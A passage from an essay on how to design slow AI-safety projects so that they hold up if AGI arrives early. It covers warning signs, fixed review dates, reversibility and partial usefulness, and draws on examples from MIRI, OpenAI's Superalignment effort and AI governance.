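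Choosing an earlier sign gives people more time but causes more false alarms. Ord recalls that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess, but computers mastered it before they could understand English. Anyone who had treated chess as the sign to drop all slow projects would have dropped them decades too soon.

Forecasts are also poor warning signs, because they change so often that a team that revised its plans each time would struggle to finish its work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion had begun to shift back toward earlier dates.

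A fixed review date avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to recognize a sign. A team can also commit to reconsidering its plan in 2029 without predicting that AGI will arrive then. Ord warns that when forecasters do name a single year, the public treats it as a promise and may dismiss the whole field if nothing happens.

### Testing the early plans

A wrong forecast does less damage to a plan that is useful when half finished. Genetic amplification is not very useful at that stage, because the children it produced would still be at school. A half-finished emulation project might be worse than none if AI developers used the results. MIRI's work on agent foundations never produced a design for a safe AI, but other researchers took up many of its ideas. The research push that MIRI began in 2017 left almost nothing behind, perhaps partly because it was secret and outsiders couldn't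 build on work they hadn't seen.

Producing results quickly protects a plan against early AGI, but the plan can still fail for other reasons. Researchers could start on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* immediately, and that work is still useful ten years later. OpenAI's four-year Superalignment plan was fairly short too, but it failed for lack of chips rather than time. The field of AI governance took about a decade to grow, but it was ready when governments wanted advice.

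Transferable skills helped the outreach plan survive several changes of strategy, because people such as Soares and Christiano could move from mathematics to other work. But AI companies wanted the same skills, so planners who teach a widely useful skill should ask who else will hire their students.

People can also correct their mistakes more easily if a plan is reversible. A donor can spend savings on something else at any time before AGI, provided the savings keep their value. Publicity is harder to take back, as the Singularity Institute found when some of the people it reached decided to build AGI. If a halt turns out to be a mistake, governments are better off with a treaty they can end easily, but such a treaty is of little use to a plan that needs 30 years.

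The early plans were weakest at stating in advance what would make people change them. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had target dates, but setting a target date doesn't settle what to do if it is missed. MIRI came closer when it scored each year's research progress against Soares's predictions. A very low score, like the ones for error tolerance, is a good warning sign if people have already agreed how to respond. A failure to deliver the computing power OpenAI promised to Superalignment could have been another warning sign, but the promise reportedly had no clear deadline.

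Organisers could design some slow projects to pass most of these tests. For example, a ten-year training programme that starts in 2027 could have its students publish something useful in their first year and teach them skills that apply to more than one kind of AI. They could also schedule a review for 2029 and agree now which results would make them move everyone to urgent work. Genetic amplification is much harder to design this way, so its supporters have to rely on either a large benefit if AGI comes late or a halt to AI development.
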